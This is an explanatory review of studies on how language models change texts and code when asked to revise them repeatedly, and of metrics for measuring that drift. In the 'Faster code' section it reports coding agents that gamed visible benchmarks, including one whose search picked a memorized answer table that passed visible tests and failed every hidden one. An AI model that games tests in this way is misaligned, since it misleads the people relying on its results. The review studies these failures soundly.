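Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, tested four models over 12 rounds on 50 problems each in coding, mathematics and scientific ideas. After the first round, each model received only its previous output and an instruction, such as "improve it" or a more specific request.

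Code got worse quickly with revision. The strongest models passed the most tests on their first attempt, with Claude Sonnet 4 reaching 90% under one instruction, but their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The design probably exaggerates the collapse, because the model no longer had a description of what the code was supposed to do, which made its task harder than that of a refiner that keeps the prompt.

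Ideas changed in whatever direction the instruction specified. When Claude had to make an idea about ocean currents "more novel and surprising", it proposed swarms of tiny sensors at first and quantum-entangled organisms by the third round. The last version described the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge, raised the idea's originality score from 6 to 9 and lowered its feasibility score from 5 to 1. Someone tracking only originality would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in feasibility.

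Accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems improved, even in late rounds, rising from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. When told to explain each step in more detail, Llama reached 82%, which is hard to believe for such a small model. By round 12, only 1% of the short phrases in these more detailed answers were new, although the researchers report that most newly correct answers appeared in rounds 8 to 12. A few new words can change a final answer, but inconsistent marking by Gemini, which graded the answers against the correct ones, could also explain part of the rise.

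A loop can also reach the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. On one problem, Claude's first two answers were wrong, the next four were right, and the last six repeated an earlier mistake, so a program that returned the final version would have given a wrong answer.

### Faster code that doesn't speed anything up

Running code gives a more objective score than a judge model, but revising code can still raise its score without making the code better. An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that spent 100 steps optimizing each program. One set of tasks, KernelBench, covered 43 small programs that run operations on a graphics chip. The agents received each program's speed when run on its own, and the researchers separately measured whether the program sped up the training of a whole model.

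In 73.8% of these optimizations, the visible score improved but the real one didn't. The figure was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of problems such as scheduling and packing, where the agents saw results for only some of the test cases.

Zhao and colleagues use the term reward hacking broadly, to cover all these cases. Some agents did exploit shortcuts, such as code that worked only for a narrow range of inputs. But if an operation takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%, which might not show up in the measurement.

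The gap between visible and real improvement grew with the number of steps. After 10 steps, the share of KernelBench tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement. After 100 steps, it was 57.8 points higher.

Asking the agents to check themselves for reward hacking had inconsistent effects. On KernelBench, 78.5% of optimizations raised only the visible score without a check. With a 15% probability of a check after each step, the rate was 61.5%, but with probabilities of 10% and 20% it was 81.6% and 79.9%. The improvement at 15% may be random, since it is hard to see why only the middle setting would work. Checking after every new best score lowered the rate to 59.1% on KernelBench but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench.

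In a more blatant case from the main SpecBench experiments, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. At one point the agent had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program instead selected a 2,900-line table of memorized answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

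### When revision does improve answers

Revision works much better when it brings in information that the model didn't have. Tao and colleagues tested the smallest possible amount by telling models whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong, without giving the correct answer:

| Model | First answer | Revised alone | Revised with the signal | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
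| Mistral-Large | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.776 | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.816 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.872 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 | 0.791 | 0.865 | 33% |

All four models improved on their first answers, partly because they kept at least 97% of the correct ones. Only Claude corrected more of its wrong answers than the 33% expected from guessing among the three remaining options.

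More detailed feedback has a much larger effect. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems in subjects including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten things that a good answer should contain. Experts who reviewed a sample considered 96% of the checklist items appropriate. When 34 models revised their answers without feedback, most made no consistent progress over five turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 31.3%, gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told which items they had missed, most of the large models passed 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

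The feedback and the score came from the same checklist, so the second result mainly shows that models can add what someone tells them is missing. An answer could satisfy all ten items and still get worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. But the result is strong evidence that when users know what an answer lacks, asking for it works.

Checking each revision before accepting it can also help. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a loop that stopped when a judge model detected no improvement won up to 72.5% of comparisons against one that kept revising. But GPT-4 judged those comparisons, so the result has the same weakness as any other score from a judge model.

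Better tests gave mixed results in SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined several features of a database, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9. The same change widened the gap for the compiler by 25 points. The researchers suggest that extra tests help when an agent can already do the work but doesn't know what is missing, and can backfire when the work is too hard.

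## What language models change when they revise a text

A revision can differ in content from its draft in four ways, regardless of how its score changes. It can omit a claim (loss), add a new one (addition), replace a claim with one that contradicts it (contradiction), or keep a claim but state it with more or less certainty.

A single edit in Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, has all four. A student had written an essay on self-driving cars, and Claude Haiku had instructions to correct its grammar:

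| Kind of change | Student's draft | After the grammar edit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The cons are "persistent" | They are just "drawbacks" |
| Addition | Nothing about costs in this passage | The transition will last until production costs fall |
| Contradiction | The perks don't outweigh the cons | The drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits |
| Certainty | "Perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready" |

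The edited passage no longer makes sense, because its conclusion that the country should wait contradicts its claim that the benefits outweigh the costs. The model may have taken the point about costs from another part of the essay or from an expert's comments, which it had also received.

For the studies in this section, researchers told general-purpose models to edit, paraphrase, simplify or translate text, usually while keeping the meaning. None of the studies tested a trained refiner such as Aligner or DiffPO. A refiner has to produce an answer that is preferred to the draft, which could lead it to change the content more. But it also receives the user's prompt, and one trained on light corrections may copy more of the draft. So the rates below may be too low or too high for refinement-based alignment.

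### Students and models revise the same essays

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from ArgRewrite-v2, a 2021 collection that predates ChatGPT. Each of 86 university students wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the piece. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They tried five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

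To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a network to convert each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then plotted every essay before and after revision on a two-dimensional map. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, nearly all in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku the least. Completing and expanding essays caused the largest shifts, but minimal edits and grammar corrections also caused large ones.

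The map should be read cautiously because embeddings respond to style as well as content, and a two-dimensional map shows only the directions in which the texts vary most. If the models' revisions helped determine those directions, any shift they shared would dominate the map. However, the pattern held with other embedding models.

Simple word counts give the same impression without these problems. The researchers compared the words in each draft and revision using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. The kinds of words changed too:

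| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | +57% to +90% | +40% to +87% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | −40% to −60% | −31% to −56% |

The last column is the best evidence that the instruction to make minimal edits failed. An editor who corrected only errors would not need to remove a third of an essay's pronouns. The expert's comments could explain some of this, because they addressed claims and evidence as well as wording, which conflicted with the request for minimal changes. But when the researchers left the comments out, the shifts in emotional language were even larger.

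The comparison shows that the models didn't make the changes the writers would have made, but a larger change isn't necessarily worse. The students may have done less than the comments asked for, and some of their essays probably needed more work.

### What happened to the arguments

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the edits pushed essays towards support for self-driving cars. They give examples but don't count how many essays changed sides, so the size of this effect is unknown.

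In one example, a student supports the cars after listing several objections, including that other industries would lose business and that the technology can't make a decision in some situations. GPT-5 mini's general revision still supports the cars, calling continued investment "the responsible course", but it reduces the objections to a remark that the technology is "imperfect".

The study's only figure for stance comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who had the model write much of their text than among those who wrote without AI. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those written without it. But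 participants chose how heavily to use the model, so people without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. Satisfaction is a kind of preference score, and here it did not reflect the loss of creativity and voice that the writers reported when asked.

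Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may be the cause, though they didn't test this. A model that learns to please people in general, without learning what a particular writer means, might drift towards whatever most readers find convincing. This would fit their finding that the revised essays contained more of both positive and negative words.

### From "may" to "is"

A revision can keep every claim in a draft and still mislead by changing how certain the claims sound. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this directly. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, the change is

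δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. Nobody can measure c(x) precisely, so Belem and colleagues estimated δ by having GPT-5.4 mini compare the source and the rewrite, labelled Text A and Text B with nothing to identify the original. The model rated which text communicated the main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", then rated the pair again with the order reversed. If both ratings favoured the same text but differed in strength, the weaker one counted. If they favoured different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The resulting score ranges from −2, where the source is clearly more certain, to 2, where the rewrite is.

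People find this judgement hard. When 129 annotators compared texts from a set of 240 pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human average. When each annotator's verdicts were compared with the average of the other annotators, the mean correlation was 0.34.

Belem and colleagues tested five models on two sets of single sentences. One set had 397 scientific findings, which the models paraphrased or rewrote as a *New York Times* journalist might. The other had 800 sentences from radiology reports, which the models paraphrased or put into simpler language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the sentence's certainty. The last two columns give the ratio of increases to decreases.

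| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
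| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised the certainty of claims more often than they lowered it, but Llama did the opposite in radiology. Larger models also changed certainty often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7% of news rewrites, and GPT-5.4 did so in 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version.

Many of these changes are small. When only rewrites judged "clearly" more certain are counted, the rates for news rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6%. The results also depend on the scorer. An older program, which rates the certainty of each text separately, found no change in 92.8% of GPT-5.4 nano's 800 radiology paraphrases, compared with 74.2% for the main judge. This is partly because the older program can miss obvious shifts. It found no change when "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which the main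 judge gave the maximum score of 2. Both methods found more increases than decreases in certainty for most models, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

The radiology sample also contains an unusually high share of uncertain statements, because the researchers chose half of its sentences for their uncertainty. When the models rewrote the findings sections of whole reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5% of sentences. In abstracts of academic papers, it changed in 15 to 25% of claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues haven't yet checked their method for whole documents against human judgements.

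The judge also detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of human journalists' published accounts of the same scientific findings, about half the rate of the best model. The comparison isn't fair, since the journalists may have had more information about the research and different aims.

Asking for accuracy helps somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the degree of certainty, distortion fell from 64.3% to 41.9% in news rewriting and from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrasing. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so a developer who looked only at average certainty might conclude that the problem was solved, even though about two in five rewrites still differed from their sources.

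Shortening partly explains why the models make findings sound more certain, because words like "may" are easy to cut. But even in news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models made about half of the findings sound more certain. The models' beliefs about the findings didn't predict the changes.

Belem and colleagues also cite Zhou and colleagues, who had earlier found that reward models and human preference data penalize expressions of uncertainty. That study looked at answers to questions, so it doesn't explain the rewrites, but it is evidence that real reward models score definite answers higher, as the judge in the village hall example did.

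### Rewriting the rewrite

Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Most of the distortion in the scientific findings came with the first rewrite, but in radiology the distortion kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while decreases in certainty stayed roughly level. In one sentence, effusions that "could" be there became ones that "may be present" and finally ones that "are present".

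If every sentence had the same 20% chance of becoming more certain in each round and never changed back, 67% would be more certain after five rounds. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are less likely to change or that some changes reverse. Sentences that are already certain also can't become much more certain. The radiology sentences had about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per hundred words as the scientific ones, which may be why they kept changing for longer.

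The method resembles the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. Perez and colleagues used it with language models to track toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used it to track facts by having models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text, translated through Thai, originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell on a passing car. By the tenth round, a bus was fined instead of the driver. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

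Mohamed and colleagues scored each version by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet split it into separate claims and check them against the original. When two small models shared the work of translating news articles through both French and Thai in each round, only 6.3% of the claims were still correct after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. Accuracy fell much less when the articles were translated through a single language closer to English, such as French. The score reflects additions and contradictions but not omissions.

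Translation into Thai is hard for small models, but paraphrasing in English also introduced factual errors. Mohamed and colleagues asked three models to rephrase 30 news articles while preserving their full meaning. The share of correct claims fell steadily over 100 rounds, and it fell fastest when all three models were used in the same chain.

Randomness in word choice made the translations worse. With almost no randomness, a French translation chain lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this stability. It treats repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, in which each new sentence depends only on the previous version. If the model always picks the most probable next word, the rewrites usually fall into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between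 "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

With random sampling, GPT-4o mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 rounds, depending on the source of the text. In a longer run, at least two thirds of the chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds. A sentence counts as different if its wording changes, even when the meaning stays the same, as when "start" replaces "begin".

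A chain of rewrites can stabilize after it has already distorted the original, so a stable text isn't necessarily a faithful one. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word increased the distortion of certainty in a single rewrite, mostly by making claims sound more certain. So a setting that preserves facts may not preserve the uncertainty expressed in the original.

Geng and colleagues also use a general property of Markov chains. If X and Y are two distributions of starting sentences and P contains the probabilities of each possible rewrite, then

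KL(XP ‖ YP) ≤ KL(X ‖ Y)

Rewriting a text can't make it easier to tell which of two drafts it came from. Suppose one newsletter draft says that compost "is" the reason for the larger harvest and another says that it "may be". In each round, the model changes "may be" to "is" with probability 0.2 and never does the reverse. The KL divergence of the first draft's output distribution from the second's falls from 1.61 after one round to 0.40 after five. By then, 67% of drafts that began with "may be" have changed to "is", and the text doesn't show which ones changed.

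A refinement loop that keeps the prompt is less prone to this kind of loss. The secretary's notes mention the extra sun, so a later revision could restore it if an earlier one dropped it. A caveat that the base model added from its own knowledge isn't in the prompt, so the loop would also have to keep the first draft to protect it in the same way.

### Missing detail in clinical notes

The clearest measurements of lost content come from hospital records. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rephrase 4.6 million clinical notes. For a small sample, they used Gemini 2.5 to split the original and rephrased versions of each note into separate facts. They measured losses by recall, the share of the original facts that the new version supports, and additions by precision,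 the share of the new version's facts that the original supports.

| Model and notes | Recall | Precision | Facts in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all sampled notes | 0.587 | 0.903 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long notes | 0.309 | 0.904 | 101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long notes in chunks | 0.794 | 0.868 | 297 |
| Mistral-7B, all sampled notes | 0.812 | 0.972 | 105 |
| Mistral-7B, long notes | 0.719 | 0.959 | 186 |
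| Mistral-7B, long notes in chunks | 0.779 | 0.938 | 251 |

Llama lost over two thirds of the facts in notes longer than 2,000 words, yet 90% of what it did write was correct.

Rephrasing the notes in chunks of about 150 words preserved far more of their content but also produced more false statements, because the model had no access to the rest of the note. Based on the averages in the table, unsupported facts in Llama's long notes rose from about 10 per note to about 39. The most common error was misreading the clinical context. The models also confused measurements, such as blood pressure and breathing rate, and sometimes made up names and dates where the hospital had removed the real ones for privacy.

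Liu and colleagues then trained one set of programs on the original notes and another on the rewritten ones, and tested each on notes of the same kind. The rewritten notes worked about as well for predicting deaths in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the patient's billing group. They did worse for assigning diagnosis codes, a task with about 8,000 possible codes in which a single missing detail can matter. The score for coding was 4 to 10% lower, but rephrasing the notes in chunks closed much of the gap.

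When the models rephrased their own output over five rounds, readmission prediction stayed stable, but diagnosis coding gradually got worse. Notes show how ill a patient is in many places, so a program can still estimate the risk of readmission after much of the detail has gone. A secondary diagnosis may appear only once, so a single omission can remove it. The researchers also retrained the prediction programs after every round, which let the programs adapt to whatever information remained.

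The study's standard instruction, which asked for "high-quality" language, changed the notes about as much as an instruction to revise them substantially. The task is close to what a refiner does, and the result suggests that a model may treat a request for better writing as permission to rewrite. These were small models, though. Liu and colleagues got similar results with two others but tested none of the strongest models.

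### When a different answer is a fuller one

Some differences from a draft are improvements. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared two versions of Llama 2: one trained only to continue text, and the chat version, which its developers had aligned with human preferences. Earlier research had found that alignment makes a model's answers more alike, and Lake and colleagues tested whether useful information is lost as a result.

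An unaligned model and its chat version each gave several answers to 434 questions on disputed topics and 50 other open-ended questions. On the disputed questions, the unaligned model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers often took different sides. The chat model more often presented both sides in one answer, and its answers were about eleven times as long. A single chat answer could therefore contain information spread over several unaligned ones. Anyone who treated one unaligned answer as the draft would count much of the chat answer as unsupported addition, although a reader would probably learn more from the chat answer.

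For the 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 then rated how fully the chat answer covered each unaligned answer and how helpful the unaligned answer was. When the chat answer left out much of an unaligned answer, that unaligned answer was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that alignment removes little useful information.

That is reasonable evidence against the idea that aligned answers are simply poorer, but it doesn't cover every kind of loss. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of whole answers, so its ratings could miss the loss of a good warning from an otherwise poor answer. The unaligned model was also weak, and some of its answers were little more than computer code, so much of its text could be cut without losing anything useful. Drafts from current chat models contain less text like this and often cover several viewpoints already. A refiner therefore probably improves them less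 by gathering information and removes more useful material when it cuts. Lake and colleagues also compared separate answers to the same question, whereas a refiner starts from an existing draft.

Their result helps explain the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment. A model that presents both sides is useful to someone who asks whether compost is worth the money. But if the model is revising a club member's letter urging the committee to buy compost, presenting both sides could defeat the letter's purpose.

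## How to measure drift alongside preference gains

Anyone measuring drift must first choose whether to compare the revision with the draft, the facts or the user's intent. Comparing it with the draft requires only the two texts, but outside evidence is needed to check the facts. Intent is the hardest to check against because only the user fully knows it.

One way to measure fidelity to intent is to have the prompt's writer also write a brief that the refiner never sees. Raters then check the revision against each point in the brief. The gardening club secretary's brief might ask for two sentences, no claim that the compost caused the larger harvest, and nothing that could sway the committee before March. The compost revision meets only the length requirement.

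### RARR scores two things at once

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is the main precedent for scoring a revision on more than one reference. Its program writes questions about a model's answer, searches the web for evidence on each, and edits the answer where the evidence conflicts with it. The paper scores the edited answer on attribution and preservation.

Attribution is the share of sentences in the revision that the evidence fully supports, according to human annotators. Preservation combines a human judgement with a count of edits:

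Pres_Lev = max(1 − Lev(x, y)/length(x), 0)

Pres_comb = Pres_intent × Pres_Lev

Here x is the draft and y is the revision. Lev is the edit distance, the fewest characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn x into y. Pres_intent is 1 if annotators decide that the revision completely preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. "Intent" means the point of the original passage, so Pres_intent measures fidelity to the draft rather than to what a user wanted.

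Either score alone is easy to cheat. An editor could replace the answer with a web page, which supports itself perfectly, or return the draft unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore also reported the harmonic mean, 2AP/(A + P), which is low if either attribution (A) or preservation (P) is low. The table compares three editors on answers that the language model PaLM wrote to factual questions:

| Editor | Attribution | Intent preserved | Combined preservation | Harmonic mean |
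|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

EFEC scored highest on attribution, often by shrinking a whole passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. The comparison is a bit unfair to EFEC because it was trained on single sentences, but the loss of content did show up in its preservation score.

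This scheme penalizes necessary corrections. Gao and colleagues edited 30 answers by hand until the evidence supported everything in them, and their preservation score was only 88%. In another case, the draft said California grows the most peaches of any state. Searching with the draft's own sentence turned up an article that supported the claim, but searching with a neutral question turned up a newer article that named South Carolina. The program then had to make a larger edit, which lowered its overall score.

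Checking sentences one by one also doesn't test whether an answer is still coherent. RARR changed a statement that Homer Simpson has five fingers to say that he has four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five.

### What each measure catches and misses

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | How much of the wording changed | Whether the meaning changed |
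| Embedding distance | Large shifts in topic or content | Single wrong details; it also reacts to style |
| KL divergence | Shifts across many answers | Claims that change within single answers |
| Claim checks in both directions | Lost, new and contradicted claims | Small changes in certainty or emphasis |
| Questions in both directions | Changed names, numbers and other specifics | Anything no question asks about |
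| Certainty ratings | "May" turning into "is" | Missing claims |
| Fact-checks of single claims | False claims | Omissions |

Edit distance can penalize a correction more than a change that introduces an error. In the secretary's 150-character draft, deleting "not" from "the compost may not be the reason" reverses the caveat but takes only four edits, counting the space, for a Pres_Lev of 0.97. Fixing the arithmetic by changing "about a fifth" to "a tenth" takes nine edits, for a lower score of 0.94.

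Embeddings and general-purpose judges have a similar problem with small details. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. Generic measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these scores. The researchers wrote the specialized programs themselves, so this figure measures agreement with their standard rather than with readers, though checking the amount of butter is a fair test.

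Their way of testing a model without reference answers is also useful. They asked the model to make an edit and then reverse it, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense and merging it again, and compared the result with the original. After ten such round trips, three frontier models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Few refinements have an exact reverse, so the method can test whether a model preserves content when editing, but not whether a particular revision is faithful.

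The KL divergence compares whole populations of answers, so it can be zero even when every draft changes, as in the village hall example.

It is more informative to compare individual claims in both directions, as in the study of clinical notes. Claims in the draft that the revision doesn't support are losses, and claims in the revision that the draft doesn't support are additions. Claims that the other text contradicts are a third category. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a coarser version, in which a language model matched the sentences of an AI-written draft with those of the experts' final report. This method counts a sentence as retained even if the experts changed it, so it would miss the removal of a qualifier such as "may".

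Automatic checkers make predictable mistakes. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists the errors of a small, one-billion-parameter checker. It accepted claims because they shared words with the source, mishandled negation, and failed to combine facts from several sentences. It also rejected claims when any part lacked explicit support. The first two errors matter most for revisions, which usually share many words with their drafts even when the meaning has changed.

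A second way to make the same comparison is to write questions from each text and check whether they can be answered from the other. For example, "What else differed between the beds?" can be answered from the newsletter draft ("the amount of sun") but not from the revision, while "What should members do this spring?" can be answered only from the revision. As with restored images, both sets are necessary. Gao and colleagues used a one-way version, in which PaLM extracted a short answer to the original question from each revised passage. They found that RARR's edits made these answers about 5% more accurate.

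Certainty needs its own rating, because a claim checker may accept "the compost raised the harvest" as a match for "the compost may have raised the harvest". The best-tested option is a comparison that Belem and colleagues developed, in which a judge sees the two texts in both orders. They validated it only for pairs of texts that make the same claim, so it should be used only on claims that the claim check finds in both texts. Raters can also use finer labels. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each of an author's claims was kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the cases tested, retracted or dropped.

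Fact-checks need a third verdict, "unverifiable", for claims that a checker can find no evidence to confirm or refute. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. As the articles moved further from the starting subjects, the share of claims confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, but the share found false stayed under 2%. Nearly all the rest were unverifiable. Counting them as false would have made the obscure articles look much less accurate, and counting them as true would have hidden the uncertainty.

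### Ten claims

Suppose a draft makes ten claims, one of them false. A refiner keeps seven of the nine true claims and drops the other two. It replaces the false claim with a true one and adds four new claims, one of which is false. The revision makes 7 + 1 + 4 = 12 claims.

Retention, the share of the draft's claims that survive, is 7/10 (0.70). The replacement and the four additions are new, so the share of new content is 5/12 (0.42). Factual accuracy rises slightly, from 9/10 (0.90) to 11/12 (0.92), even though the revision lost two true claims and gained a false one.

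The table compares it with four other revisions of the same draft:

| Revision | Retention | New content | Accuracy | True claims lost | Errors removed | False claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| An exact copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the error and nothing else | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swaps one true claim for another | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
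| Cuts everything except one true claim | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

A refiner that fixes an error and one that swaps a true claim for another get the same scores for retention and new content. The swap is roughly what happened when the line about compost and water replaced the mention of the sun. Accuracy separates the two refiners, but it is also perfect for a revision that discards almost everything. A weighted average of the three scores wouldn't solve this, because some other pair of good and bad revisions would then get the same score.

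The last three columns avoid this by sorting each change by its effect. Filling them in requires knowing whether each changed claim was originally true, which takes more work than measuring distance. The three true additions appear in none of these columns. Whether those additions are useful or unwanted depends on what the user wanted, so that has to be decided from the brief.

*Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of how clinicians edit AI-written hospital summaries, gives a good rule for dividing changes into atomic edits, each of which is the smallest change that has a single reason. If a clinician shortens "fever and cough" to "fever" because the patient had no cough, that is one atomic edit, and its reason is an unsupported symptom. Recording the reasons makes it easy to separate corrections from other edits.

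Liao and colleagues' results show how much this separation can matter. They asked several models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two PhD students then checked 58 of the claims in rewrites by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, against the full papers. Both students found that the model had changed 48 of them, all of which a plain drift score would have counted against it. But they agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted, mostly because the original text had overstated something, and that 10 were unnecessary.

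Claims also differ in importance. The newsletter can drop the word "new" from "the new compost" without harm, but not its mention of the sun. Raters should mark the most important claims before they see any revision, since a polished revision could influence what they think was important.

### How often claim checkers are wrong

Counting claims by hand is slow, so most studies will use a program that checks whether a source text supports a claim. The usual test of these checkers is LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Its main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

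As of mid-November 2026, the best systems score about 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports 79.51% for a system that combines three models and lists a single model, nimble-v4-max, at 79.45%, which is a statistical tie. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they also released its verdict on every claim. GauntletScore accepts 81.9% of supported claims and catches 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepts 89.1% of supported claims but catches only 66.6% of unsupported ones.

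With error rates like these, false alarms would outnumber real losses in a light edit. If a refiner keeps 95 of 100 claims, a checker with GauntletScore's error rates would wrongly report about 17 of the 95 as lost and catch about 4 of the 5 that were lost, so about four in five of its warnings would be false. The real share should be lower, though we can't assume by how much, because a light edit leaves most sentences unchanged and those are easy to match.

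Errors also shrink the differences between refiners. If the true retention is r, the measured retention is on average

0.819r + 0.228(1 − r) = 0.228 + 0.591r

The checker measures a true retention of 0.70 as 0.64, and a 10-point gap between two refiners as about 6 points. Solving the equation for r corrects this, but only with the right rates, which vary a lot. GauntletScore catches 93% of the unsupported claims in one dataset and 58% in another. Anyone using a checker to measure drift should therefore have people label a few hundred claims from the actual drafts and revisions, and estimate the rates from those labels.

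The dataset with the 58% rate most resembles refinement. It pairs long news articles with summaries of several sentences that are mostly right but often have one wrong detail. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and the single model caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson looked at 15 cases that only the full system got right, and eight of them depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. That supports splitting a revision into claims before checking it.

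Requiring a second checker to agree makes accepted claims more reliable, but it doesn't help find more of the correct ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes checks on whether numbers in AI-written papers come from the recorded results. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 102 claims, 91 of them correctly. When a rule-based program also had to accept each claim, 51 of 52 acceptances were correct, but these covered only about half of the claims that deserved acceptance.

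Different checkers can also give very different totals. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI answers based on Reddit posts, one checker marked 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported and another marked 11.0%, but both ranked finance as the worst subject. Comparisons made with one checker are probably more reliable than its absolute rates, and a test for a tradeoff depends mostly on comparisons.

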